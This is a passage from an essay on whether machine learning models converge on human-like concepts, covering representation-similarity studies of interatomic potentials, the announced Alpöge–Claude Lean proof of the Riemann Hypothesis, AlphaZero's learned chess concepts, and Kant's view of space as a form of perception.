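*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models from about 20 families. Some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input. Others take molecules written as text in SMILES notation, in which ethanol is "CCO", or proteins represented as sequences or structures. The researchers also included three general language models, each with three prompts. They gave the models up to 50,000 structures from each dataset. Where a model produced one vector per atom, they averaged those vectors over all the atoms in a structure.

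Their main measure combines CKA with neighbour overlap. It multiplies the similarities of two items in the two models, as CKA does, but counts only pairs that are close neighbours in both:

$$\text{Align}(K,L) = \sum_{i,j} \alpha(i,j)\,\bar{K}_{ij}\,\bar{L}_{ij} \qquad\quad \text{score} = \frac{\text{Align}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{Align}(K,K)\,\text{Align}(L,L)}}$$

$\bar{K}_{ij}$ and $\bar{L}_{ij}$ are the centred similarities of items $i$ and $j$ in the two models, and $\alpha(i,j)$ is 1 if $j$ is among the 25 nearest neighbours of $i$ in both, and 0 otherwise. Another measure, distance correlation, compares all the distances between items at once. A third estimates how many dimensions a model's vectors actually occupy. The last, information imbalance, takes each item's nearest neighbour in one model and measures its rank among that item's neighbours in the other.

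The representations of models that use atomic positions agreed strongly with one another. They agreed less with those of models that read SMILES, but still more than the representations of the best pairs of image and language models in the study by Huh and colleagues. Edamadaka and colleagues attribute the agreement with SMILES models to the small molecules in this test being close to their resting shapes, which the bonds recorded in SMILES largely determine. The general language models' representations also agreed with those of the SMILES models when the input was SMILES, but were close to noise when the input was a list of atomic coordinates.

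The researchers then measured how well each potential predicted the energies of materials in the OMat24 dataset. The more accurate a potential was, the more it agreed with the most accurate one, UMA Medium. But UMA Medium and many of the other accurate models had trained on OMat24. Edamadaka and colleagues found that, on these materials, models of different designs trained on the same data agree more than models of the same design trained on different data. Shared training data could therefore raise both accuracy and agreement. It can't fully explain the trend, which also appears among models of different sizes that share a design and training data, although there are few sizes to compare.

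The pattern was different for unfamiliar structures. Most of the potentials had been trained on inorganic materials, so the researchers tested them on OMol25, a collection of molecules, many of them large and complex.

| | Familiar materials (OMat24) | Unfamiliar molecules (OMol25) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy predictions | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Agreement about close neighbours | Higher | Lower |
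| Agreement across the whole collection | Lower | Higher |
| What similar models have in common | Training data | Design |

On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models had similar representations that lacked information needed for accurate predictions. The measures of overall similarity were highest where the models were least reliable. High agreement can therefore mean that models are missing the same information, which is a serious problem for any argument that representations are true because models agree on them.

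### A map drawn from reference atoms

Li and Walsh of Imperial College London compared seven potentials in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025). Four were versions of a design called MACE, two were Orb models and one was a SevenNet model. Li and Walsh compared how the models represented 282,847 individual atoms in 27,136 crystals, rather than how they represented whole structures.

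To put the models in a common coordinate system, they chose up to 400 reference atoms, or anchors, and used 100 for most of the analysis. They then replaced each atom's vector $e_i$ with its similarities to the anchors' vectors $a_1, \ldots, a_K$ in the same model:

$$z_i = [\cos(e_i,a_1),\ \cos(e_i,a_2),\ \ldots,\ \cos(e_i,a_K)]$$

Suppose one model gives an atom the vector (3, 4) and two anchors the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The atom's new coordinates are its cosine similarities to the anchors, 0.6 and 0.8. If a second model's vectors are the same three rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in length, the new coordinates are the same, so differences in rotation and scale disappear.

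On the new map, elements from the same column of the periodic table lay close together in all seven models, and the halogens followed their usual order from fluorine to iodine. An untrained network didn't show this pattern. The potentials received the type of each atom, but they learned from energies and forces rather than from the columns of the table, so the grouping is a match with a human concept. Human choices may also have contributed to it, however. Chemists often look for new materials by replacing an element with a similar one, so chlorine and bromine may appear in similar crystals partly because of what people choose to calculate.

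The numerical scores were mixed. When Li and Walsh rotated one model's map onto another's, the MACE models trained on the same materials matched with scores above 0.86 out of 1. But neighbour overlap stayed below 0.38 for every pair of models, and was close to zero between the Orb models and the rest. Li and Walsh conclude that the models share a global geometry but differ locally. Gröger and colleagues found the reverse for images and text. *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, Kakar's university news article on the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, reports the convergence but not the low overlap.

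A smaller test suggests that the models represent a material's composition in fairly similar ways, but the effect of rearranging its atoms much less similarly. For an oxide of sodium, manganese, cobalt and nickel, the average vectors of five of the six other models had cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.87 with those of the largest MACE model. Li and Walsh then took two crystal forms of titanium dioxide, which contain the same elements in the same proportions, and compared the direction from one form to the other in each model. The similarities were only 0.14 to 0.47.

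### Why the two studies disagree

The results conflict most clearly on the version of Orb that derives its forces from an energy. Edamadaka and colleagues found that it agreed strongly with MACE, while Li and Walsh found almost no neighbour overlap. Both used measures based on close neighbours, so the difference between local and global agreement can't fully explain the conflict. Their tests also differed in strength, scale and data preparation, and Shi and colleagues attribute the conflicts over image and language models to such differences.

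Li and Walsh divided the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct items across the two lists. Two lists of ten that share five items score 5/15, or 0.33, instead of the 0.50 that the usual neighbour overlap would give. Their highest possible score of 0.38 therefore corresponds to an ordinary overlap of at most 0.55. Li and Walsh's collection was also larger. Twenty-five neighbours are the closest 0.05 per cent of 50,000 structures, but would be the closest 0.009 per cent of all the atoms in their study. Shi and colleagues showed for images that comparing a fixed number of neighbours becomes a finer test as the collection grows.

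The anchors also lowered the scores. Li and Walsh measured neighbour overlap after converting the vectors to make the models comparable, and report that the overlap was significantly higher before the conversion. Neighbour overlap doesn't need common coordinates, so the conversion was unnecessary for this measure and caused some of the local disagreement.

The studies also compared different things. Averaging a model's descriptions of all the atoms in a structure keeps the overall composition but hides differences between atoms. *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Chorna, Tisi and colleagues, 2025) found that models differed much more when their descriptions of a structure also included how its atoms vary around the average.

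Neither study used null calibration, but chance is unlikely to explain the high scores in such large collections. With 25 neighbours among 50,000 structures, the overlap expected by chance is 0.0005. The correction matters more for the low scores, because a value that looks like zero on a chart may still be many times the chance level. A more informative correction would shuffle structures only among those with the same chemical formula. Any agreement left after that correction would have to come from how the models represent the arrangement of atoms, not just from the list of elements they all receive.

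### The same energy from different descriptions

Chorna and colleagues tested four potentials by predicting one model's vectors from another's. With a single linear formula for all atoms, the average error was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is perfect, leaving about 44 per cent of the variation unexplained. Separate formulas for small neighbourhoods reduced the error to 0.37. They conclude that each model encodes chemistry in its own way, and note that a model could store the energy in one number of its vector and use the others for something unrelated.

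Even the numbers that determine the energy can have different scales in different models. Suppose one model stores two quantities, $a$ and $b$, and computes the energy as $2a + 3b$, while another stores $10a$ and $b/10$ and computes it as $0.2(10a) + 30(b/10)$. Both always give the same energy, but differences in $a$ dominate the distances in the second model.

Shi and colleagues studied this freedom in simple linear networks trained to reproduce their input. Without further constraints, none of 48 pairs of networks passed the tests for matching neighbours, distances or CKA, with any finite amount of training data. With a penalty on large weights, the networks' representations reliably matched once there was enough data. More complicated image networks sometimes had matching neighbours without the penalty, so the result doesn't transfer directly to models of atoms. But it shows that training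 on the same task with plenty of data doesn't always produce a shared representation, and that a routine training choice can determine whether it does.

### Symmetry supplied by engineers

Rotating a crystal leaves its energy unchanged and rotates its forces by the same angle. Engineers build this rule into MACE and SevenNet, which are called equivariant because their outputs are guaranteed to follow the rotation. The Orb models don't have this guarantee.

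Li and Walsh tested the effect on atoms that occupy equivalent positions in a crystal. MACE gave many such atoms identical vectors, and SevenNet did too, apart from small rounding errors. The Orb models never did, and their vectors changed when the researchers rotated a crystal of barium, cerium and oxygen. Li and Walsh link this failure to errors in the crystal vibrations that Orb predicted.

Built-in symmetry can also raise neighbour overlap directly. If a crystal contains three equivalent oxygen atoms, every equivariant model places them at the same point, so each atom's two nearest neighbours are the other two. Two such models would agree on those neighbours even before training. Averaging over the crystal removes this advantage, which may help explain why Orb looked very different from MACE in the Imperial study but very similar in the other study.

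Edamadaka and colleagues found that symmetry doesn't have to be built into a model. The energy-based Orb model was trained with a penalty for violating rotational symmetry, and it agreed with equivariant models much more than the Orb model that predicts forces directly did. However, the two Orb models differ in how they compute forces as well as in the penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry.

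PET-MAD, one of the potentials in Chorna and colleagues' study, learned symmetry from rotated copies of its training examples. Although it had the smallest training set, its vectors predicted the other models' vectors slightly better than those models' vectors predicted one another. Its vectors also gave the linear formula two to four times as many numbers to use.

Rotational symmetry is a real property of nature, so models that share it have something true in common. But engineers already knew about this symmetry and supplied it through the model's design, a training penalty, or rotated examples. Similarity that depends on this help is not independent evidence that models discover the symmetry themselves.

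### Shared physics or shared calculations

Potentials learn from numbers instead of human descriptions, so ordinary language can't be the source of their agreement. But human choices still affect the calculations that produce those numbers. Most of the materials models that Edamadaka and colleagues compared had learned from energies calculated with an approximation called PBE. If PBE makes a certain bond slightly too long, the models trained on it will tend to learn the same error, and their agreement will reflect the approximation as well as the atoms.

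Chorna and colleagues compared MACE models trained on two datasets that differed only in whether the calculations used the PBE or r2SCAN approximation. The models' representations differed about as much as those of MACE models trained on different collections of materials. But three sizes of MACE trained on the same materials data had representations that predicted one another almost perfectly. The choice of approximation therefore seems to affect what a model learns. However, different sizes of another MACE model, all trained on the same organic-molecule data, had considerably different representations.

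That organic model, MACE-OFF, was also an exception in Edamadaka and colleagues' study. It predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representation was only weakly similar to those of the other accurate models. The researchers suggest that it had learned a representation that works for a narrow range of molecules. But it had also learned from different structures and a different approximation to quantum theory, so the weak similarity could equally mean that the other models agree partly because they learned from shared calculations.

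The agreement between potentials and SMILES models is better evidence that their similarities come from the physical world, because the SMILES models didn't train on quantum-mechanical energies. They learned from a human notation for bonds, while the potentials learned from positions and calculated forces. The two kinds of data contain different human choices. Even so, the agreement may reflect little more than which elements a molecule contains and how they are bonded.

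Researchers could test whether models agree because of the physics or because of the calculations behind their training data. They could train the same model design on the same structures, using energies calculated with several approximations of increasing accuracy. If the models agree because of the physics, their representations should become more alike as the approximations approach the true energies. If they agree because of the calculations, models trained on the same approximation should remain most alike, even on materials for which experiments show that the approximation is wrong.

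## Whether AI research mathematics uses human concepts

Models of atoms can share an error because they all learned from the same approximate calculations. Theorems avoid this kind of error because they follow from axioms alone, but most have many possible proofs, which can rely on very different concepts. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's language model, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, open since 1859. The proof is long and important enough to test whether an AI system organises mathematics as people do.

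### A statement about prime numbers

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, are divisible only by 1 and themselves. The number of primes below a given limit is quite predictable, even though individual primes seem to appear at random. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) gives the example of the primes below a million. There are 78,498, and a formula that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss predicts 78,627. The Riemann Hypothesis implies that the error in this formula never grows much faster than the square root of the limit.

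The hypothesis itself concerns the zeta function, which Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, introduces as a sum over all whole numbers that equals a product over all primes:

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{p\ \text{prime}} \frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

The two sides are equal because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of ½.

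Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the count of primes, and its real part determines how fast the wave grows. A zero with real part ¾ would add a wave that grows like $x^{3/4}$, which is a thousand times larger than $x^{1/2}$ when $x$ is a trillion.

### What the computer check establishes

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

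A day later, the maintainers of Lean's main library, Mathlib, and the wider Lean community declared full confidence in the proof in a Lean community blog post, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a check at the University of Waterloo covered nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results and found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

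A machine can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. People have to judge that, but they only need to read a few lines and the definitions behind them. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already written those definitions for Mathlib, together with a formal statement of the hypothesis.

The check gives very strong reason to believe the theorem, but it doesn't explain why the argument works. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years before awarding its million-dollar prize for a solution, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

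### Divisibility against size

Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof for a similar problem in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Roughly, Stepanov proved an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero many times over at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

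Stepanov used derivatives to show that the zeros repeat, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Repeated divisibility is a rough substitute. A positive whole number divisible by $2^{10}$, $3^{10}$ and $5^{10}$ must be at least $30^{10}$, or about 590 trillion. If another argument shows that the number is smaller, at least one of those primes must divide it fewer than ten times. *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech news report on Root.cz, describes this kind of conflict between divisibility and size as one of the proof's central ideas.

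The proof uses theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another, to build its substitute for repeated zeros. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he had the idea of chaining these lifts and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. For a sum over primes up to $X$, the chain has about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this step to astonish other mathematicians.

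*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* shows how a limit on primes leads to the hypothesis. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) illustrates the argument with the sum

$$G(y) = \sum_{n\le y}\Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n}-1\right) - y\log y + (1+\gamma)\,y$$

where $\Lambda(n)$ is $\log p$ if $n$ is a power of the prime $p$ and zero otherwise, and $\gamma$ is about 0.577. For $y = 10$, the sum over prime powers is 9.11. The other terms subtract 7.25, which leaves 1.86. If the hypothesis is true, $G(y)$ stays within about $0.046\sqrt{y}$ of 1.84.

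The hard part of the proof shows that suitable combinations of such sums stay below $x^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$ over long ranges of $x$, however small $\varepsilon$ is. A zero with a real part above ½ would eventually make them exceed this bound, so no such zero exists. The zeta function's symmetry pairs every zero of real part $a$ with one of real part $1-a$, so none has a real part below ½ either.

Besides theta lifts, the hard part uses Galois representations, which express the symmetries of equations as matrices, and bounds in the tradition of the number theorist Kenkichi Iwasawa, all of which come from existing number theory. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao had expected such a problem to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, concludes that the proof needed no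 new type of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell. The proof may still contain a new connection, since it links primes to elliptic curves in a way that Root.cz calls surprising.

The division of credit comes from Alpöge's account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. He admits that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them draws on a machine-written summary. UA.News' *Anthropic mathematician claims proof of Riemann hypothesis using AI* reports that the number theorist Andrew Granville criticised the four-page announcement as unclear. An earlier attempt suggests that human guidance mattered. Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis, and it failed. It did raise the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent.

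### Shorter proofs and missing explanations

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two much shorter Lean versions written by Claude. Mathematicians have begun to explain the argument in ordinary mathematical language, often with help from AI. Rubinstein wrote a guide to the case of the zeta function, and *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that leaves one essential estimate unproved.

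| Version | Length | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof, 20 November | About 17 million lines | Almost any explanation |
| Readable Lean version, 25 November | About 300,000 lines of code | A complete reading by a mathematician |
| Compact Lean version, 25 November | About 76,000 lines of code | The same |
| Rubinstein's draft, 22 November | 265 pages | Proofs of 13 hypotheses |
| Two longer accounts | 1,155 and 1,687 pages | A full independent review by people |
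| Holtz's derivation, 2 December | Short | Proof of the main arithmetic bound |

The original's length is a poor measure of how alien its reasoning is. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, a Chinese news report, the final argument needs only 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest builds tools, many from well-established theories nobody had yet added to Mathlib. Alpöge also said that the written proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later called this a joke and acknowledged that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material.

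Sernau shortened the proof, starting by replacing defined terms with their full definitions. This produced one long, flat argument in which he and Claude could see repetitions that the division into files had hidden. They simplified the argument and then reorganised it using definitions again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. So Claude wrote at least two very differently organised proofs of the same theorem, and neither the theorem nor the model determined a single way of dividing up the argument.

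### Familiar definitions in an unfamiliar order

A proof can use human definitions without being organised as a person would organise it. Some human definitions were unavoidable in this problem, because a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has to concern the zeta function, and a Lean proof that relies on Mathlib has to use Mathlib's version of it. Mathematicians from another civilisation would also need some equivalent of the zeta function to prove the same statement, so its presence is not evidence of how Claude reasons.

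The statement doesn't require theta lifts or Galois representations, so their use is better evidence of shared concepts. But Claude learned from human mathematical writing, which discusses both at length, so this agreement could easily come from its training data.

The organisation of the proof is more informative, and mathematicians have given mixed reports of it. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, was shocked that the proof used so many of the ideas he had worked with fifteen years earlier, when he studied the zeta function through random matrices. But he finds even the readable version inelegant. By the time he wrote, contributors had made more than 2,000 further changes to it but had removed only 1.5 per cent of the definitions and results on which the final theorem depends. Dehaye had a stake in the comparison because he had been developing his own shorter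 version.

HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, a Japanese summary of a WIRED article, reports that an AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis and that much of the proof is counterintuitive to humans. The mathematician Abhishek Saha, quoted in the summary, says that knowing a proof exists is different from understanding it. He expects mathematicians to be able to shorten the proof to under 10,000 readable pages, and perhaps under 1,000. The proof may seem less strange as they do so, because new human proofs can also seem strange until someone finds a better explanation.

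The Riemann proof is a single case, but the month before, on 6 October 2026, another AI company, OpenAI, released more than 700 manuscripts on nearly 400 families of problems, claiming to have solved many open questions. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) notes that many of the manuscripts contain sophisticated explanations and unexpected connections between ideas. This counts against the view that AI systems produce only long, shapeless derivations.

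But a language model can also learn from papers how mathematicians usually explain their work, so a readable introduction doesn't show that the concepts in it guided the search for the proof. To show that, researchers would need to intervene on the model's internal representations while it works, for example on its representation of a theta lift. Without such an experiment, the manuscripts mainly show that a model can present its results in terms that people recognise.

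### Limits of memory or the structure of mathematics

Even if a model's concepts match people's, it isn't clear why people have those concepts. One view is that they suit the limits of human memory and attention. A definition replaces a long description with a single word, which shortens mathematics greatly when definitions build on each other. For example, if there are twenty definitions and each one after the first uses the previous one twice, the twentieth contains the first 524,288 times when written out in full. Nobody can follow an argument written that way, so people divide mathematics into pieces small enough to think about.

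A system with a larger working memory might divide it differently or less often. Sernau's method gives this some support, because writing out the definitions revealed simplifications that the shorter form had hidden. But he and Claude then reintroduced definitions. Any reasoner with finite memory benefits from abbreviations, so a larger memory may change the size of the concepts without removing the need for them.

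The opposing view is that good concepts follow the structure of mathematics. Some definitions turn out to be useful far beyond their original purpose, which would be surprising if they were only aids to memory. Hadari and Koberda mention Property (T), a technical condition on groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. It looked obscure when David Kazhdan introduced it, but it has consequences across many areas. In the early nineteenth century, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky independently arrived at hyperbolic geometry, in which a line has many parallels through the same point. But both had learned Euclidean geometry, so their agreement could also reflect what they had been taught.

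Connections between fields are another reason to favour this view. Stepanov's argument was about polynomials, but a version of it helped with whole numbers. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile quoted by IBTimes Australia, compares a proof that people understand to a Rosetta Stone that would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. If two fields have the same structure, even a learner with a much better memory than a person's should benefit from noticing it.

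Both views can be right. The structure of mathematics may determine which abbreviations save the most work, and a reasoner's limits may determine how many it needs. To separate these influences, researchers would have to use learners not trained on human mathematics and vary their memory while keeping the axioms the same.

### Concepts learned from rules alone

Douglas Lenat's program AM, from the 1970s, started with basic ideas about sets and a few hundred rules for judging which ideas were interesting. It then defined numbers, multiplication and primes. Lenat later acknowledged that much of its success came from the programming language, Lisp, in which short random changes to a program often produced meaningful mathematics. AM had no human theorems to copy, but people designed both its language and its rules for judging what was interesting, as they did for the later physics program AI-Newton.

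In 2024, Gabriel Poesia and colleagues trained a system called Minimo from axioms for logic, arithmetic and groups. It proposed its own conjectures, tried to prove them, and learned to propose harder ones that it could still prove. This shows that a learner can improve at mathematics without human proofs. But Minimo worked within the vocabulary of those axioms, so it offers little evidence about whether such a learner would invent the same definitions as people.

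Researchers have studied learned concepts in more detail in AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, with the rules but no human games. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for human chess concepts in its network, such as the balance of pieces, threats of checkmate and king safety. They could read many of these from the network's activity, and more accurately as training progressed. Their estimates of each piece's value in AlphaZero's evaluations also moved towards the values in chess manuals, where a knight is worth about three pawns and a queen about nine.

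AlphaZero didn't learn from human games, so the match between its concepts and human ones must come from the rules of chess, the way the network learns, or both. The rules plausibly explain the concept of piece value, since a queen can reach more squares than a knight. But the researchers tested only for concepts on a human list, and finding a concept in the network's activity doesn't show that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves.

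AlphaZero's openings also developed differently from people's, which shows that two learners can reach similar judgements by different routes. In early recorded games, people mostly opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and they tried more first moves over time. AlphaZero started with a wide range of first moves and narrowed it.

Lisa Schut and colleagues later searched AlphaZero for concepts that human games did not contain. They kept those that another network could learn from examples, and then used chess puzzles to teach them to four grandmasters. Afterwards, all four solved more new puzzles of the same kind than they had before. AlphaZero had therefore learned ideas outside normal human play, at least some of which human experts could learn too.

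Chess is still a limited model for mathematics because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and the learner can use that result to work out what matters. Axioms imply infinitely many theorems, nearly all of them dull, and there is no comparable score for them, so someone has to decide which are worth proving. Two systems with the same axioms might develop different concepts simply because they pursue different questions.

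### Raising separate mathematical communities

Hadari and Koberda propose to study these influences by experiment. In a programme they call natural mathematics, researchers would create artificial communities, let each develop its own mathematics under different conditions, and compare the concepts that emerge. They describe a community's practice by six components:

$$\mathcal{P} = (L, S, R, Q, M, \kappa)$$

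The first five symbols come from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. $L$ is the community's language, $S$ the statements it accepts, $R$ its forms of reasoning, $Q$ the questions it considers important, and $M$ its standards and goals. Hadari and Koberda add $\kappa$ for the community's cognitive and computational capacities, including memory, time, how its members communicate, and their ability to form and retain abstractions.

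Communities with the same practice can organise what they know in different ways, so a single run would not be enough. For example, researchers could give 50 communities the same axioms, questions and standards, but give 25 of them much less memory. If 24 communities in each half defined prime numbers, that concept would be robust to the change. If 20 of the low-memory communities defined mathematical groups but only three of the others did, limited memory would probably be part of the reason they developed the concept.

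Hadari and Koberda also distinguish concepts that are logically possible from those that a community can reach. A useful definition may be consistent with the axioms but too complex for the community's members to form, even with unlimited time. They would therefore record each community's whole history, including failed attempts, not just its final theorems. If a community never defines groups, the history might show whether it tried and failed or never had a reason to try.

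Choosing the starting system is a serious difficulty. Communities built from Claude or other language models would begin with human concepts, so their agreement would not be independent. Systems that start from axioms alone avoid this problem, but those built so far are much weaker. Minimo, for instance, is far from developing anything like a theory of theta lifts.

Researchers would also have to recognise a concept when it appears in an unfamiliar form. Hadari and Koberda suggest translating the communities' goals into a common reference language, but a translation based on human mathematics could hide the differences the experiment is meant to find. Researchers could reduce this risk by giving one community's definitions to another and measuring whether those definitions shorten the second community's proofs. This would test whether a concept is useful to a different kind of mathematician,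 even if no person has a name for it.

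## Whether the perceiver supplies the mathematical form of nature

Even if every artificial community developed the same mathematics, the agreement could come from something the communities share rather than from the world. Immanuel Kant made a similar claim about people in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He argued that people perceive everything in space and time because of how their minds work, and that mathematics applies to nature for the same reason. He accepted that something exists apart from human minds, but doubted that this was true of mathematized nature, nature as physics describes it with measured quantities and equations.

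### Space as a form of perception

Kant calls knowledge a priori if it doesn't depend on experience, and synthetic if it goes beyond the definitions of the words used to state it. He thought geometry was both. For example, he argued that the definitions of "two" and "straight line" don't imply that two straight lines can't enclose a space. Experience can't establish this either, because it could only show that two straight lines never have enclosed a space, not that they never could.

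He also distinguishes concepts, which classify things, from intuitions, which are direct awareness of a particular thing. The concept "furniture" covers many objects, while an intuition picks out that desk there. He gives four arguments that space is an intuition people have before any experience:

1. People can't learn about space by noticing that things are apart, because to perceive them as apart is already to place them in space.
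2. People can imagine space without objects, but they can't imagine that there is no space.
3. People build a complex concept from simpler ones they already grasp. Space doesn't work this way, because every place is a part marked off within one single space.
4. People think of space as containing infinitely many places, and no finite mind could grasp a concept with infinitely many components.

Kant then asks how anyone could be directly aware of something before encountering it. He answers that space must be the form in which human perception arranges whatever affects it. Geometry describes this form, so everything people perceive outside themselves has to fit geometry.

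The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Views on Space and Time* (2009) discusses an example from the philosopher Daniel Warren that helps assess Kant's argument about things being apart. People can see that one light is brighter than another without first having an idea of a "brightness space", so Kant's argument works only if spatial relations are different. They may well be, since it is hard to think of two things as a metre apart without thinking of them as in space. The argument from infinity is easier to resist, because an empiricist can deny that people represent space as infinite.

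Kant says that even the round shape of raindrops, and the space they fall through, belong only to human perception, though most people would call a rainbow an appearance and the raindrops the real thing. He denies that this makes the drops an illusion, because they appear in space to every human observer. He treats colours and tastes differently, since they can vary from person to person and don't support any a priori science.

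In the nineteenth century, the philosopher Adolf Trendelenburg objected that Kant had overlooked the possibility that space is both the form of human perception and a feature of things themselves. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz later gave a biological reason to expect this. A foal's hoof suits the ground before the foal has ever stood on it, because its ancestors lived on similar ground. The mind's way of arranging perceptions could likewise precede an individual's experience and still reflect the world in which the species evolved. Kant would reply that evolution could produce only a useful fit, not the certainty he claimed for geometry, but this reply depends on geometry having that certainty.

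### How perception would explain physics

If Kant is right, geometry applies to the world because people imagine figures and perceive objects in the same space. What they prove about an imagined triangle therefore also holds for a triangular field. *Bohr, QBism, and Beyond* (Mohrhoff, 2019), a paper sympathetic to Kant, gives this explanation.

Kant extends the explanation from geometry to laws of nature. To perceive lightning and thunder as connected events, and not just as a flash followed by a noise in one's own mind, a person has to think of them as linked by a rule. To perceive the Earth and the Moon as objects that exist together, a person has to think of them as affecting each other by a rule, and Newton's law of gravity is such a rule. On this view, people can perceive an objective world only by thinking of it as governed by laws, so it's no surprise that scientists find laws in it.

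This explains why there are laws, but not which ones. Kant did try to connect the inverse-square law with the form of space. An influence that spreads evenly from a point covers a sphere with an area of $4\pi r^2$, so its strength at distance $r$ falls as $1/r^2$. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the same reasoning gives

$$F \propto \frac{1}{r^{\,d-1}}$$

But the force that binds protons and neutrons together acts in the same three-dimensional space and weakens far faster than an inverse square, becoming negligible beyond a few millionths of a billionth of a metre. The form of space is therefore compatible with more than one law of force, and physicists needed experiments to find out which law each force follows.

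Kant says that we can speak of space "solely from the human standpoint" and can't judge whether other thinking beings perceive in the same way. He adds that all finite thinking beings might share the forms of human perception, but that these forms would still belong to perception even if they did.

### Curved space

Kant took Euclid's geometry to be the geometry of space. One of Euclid's axioms, the parallel postulate, implies that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point not on it. In *Computational Platonism*, Asvin G (2026) compares the postulate to a scientific theory based on long experience with ruler and compass. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians found consistent geometries without the postulate.

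The surface of a sphere gives a simple example of a geometry that differs from Euclid's. The straightest lines on it are great circles, such as the equator, and the angles of a triangle add up to

$$\alpha + \beta + \gamma = \pi + \frac{A}{R^2}$$

where $A$ is the triangle's area and $R$ is the sphere's radius. A triangle that runs from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around it and back to the pole has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees instead of 180. Any two lines of longitude meet at both poles, so two of these lines do enclose a space.

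The existence of such geometries doesn't refute Kant, who called geometry synthetic partly because one can deny its axioms without contradiction. General relativity is a more serious problem for him, because it uses curved geometry to describe the actual world. According to the theory, the Earth's mass makes its radius about 1.5 millimetres longer than Euclid's geometry would predict from its surface area. Light from a distant quasar can also pass on both sides of a galaxy and reach the Earth from two directions, so two of the straightest paths through spacetime meet twice.

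Not all of Kant's examples fared equally badly.

| Kant's example | Status in modern physics |
|---|---|
| Two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third | Still true in curved space, if the sides are the shortest paths |
| Two straight lines can't enclose a space | False for the straightest lines in some curved spaces |
| Space has three dimensions | True in all well-tested theories, though string theory adds more |

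The philosopher Moritz Schlick took the failure of Euclid's geometry to show that geometry was not synthetic a priori, and concluded that nothing was, as *Kant, Schlick and Friedman on Space, Time and Gravity* (2018) recounts. This doesn't follow, because losing the best example of a kind of knowledge doesn't show that there are no others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Early Philosophical Interpretations of General Relativity*, the claim nevertheless became a cornerstone of logical empiricism, the movement that based knowledge on experience and logic alone. An older edition of the entry says more bluntly that the claim "by no means follows from relativity theory".

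The paper on Schlick also describes a rival theory, massive spin-2 gravity, that would suit Kant better. In this theory the particle that carries gravity has a tiny mass, whereas in general relativity it would have none. The theory can presumably match general relativity as closely as one likes while keeping a flat background geometry of space and time. So the success of general relativity may not prove that the underlying geometry is curved. But this helps Kant only a little, because physicists could detect the flat background only indirectly, through observations over large distances. They would then know it from experience, and Kant thought geometry needed no support from experience.

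### A framework that can change

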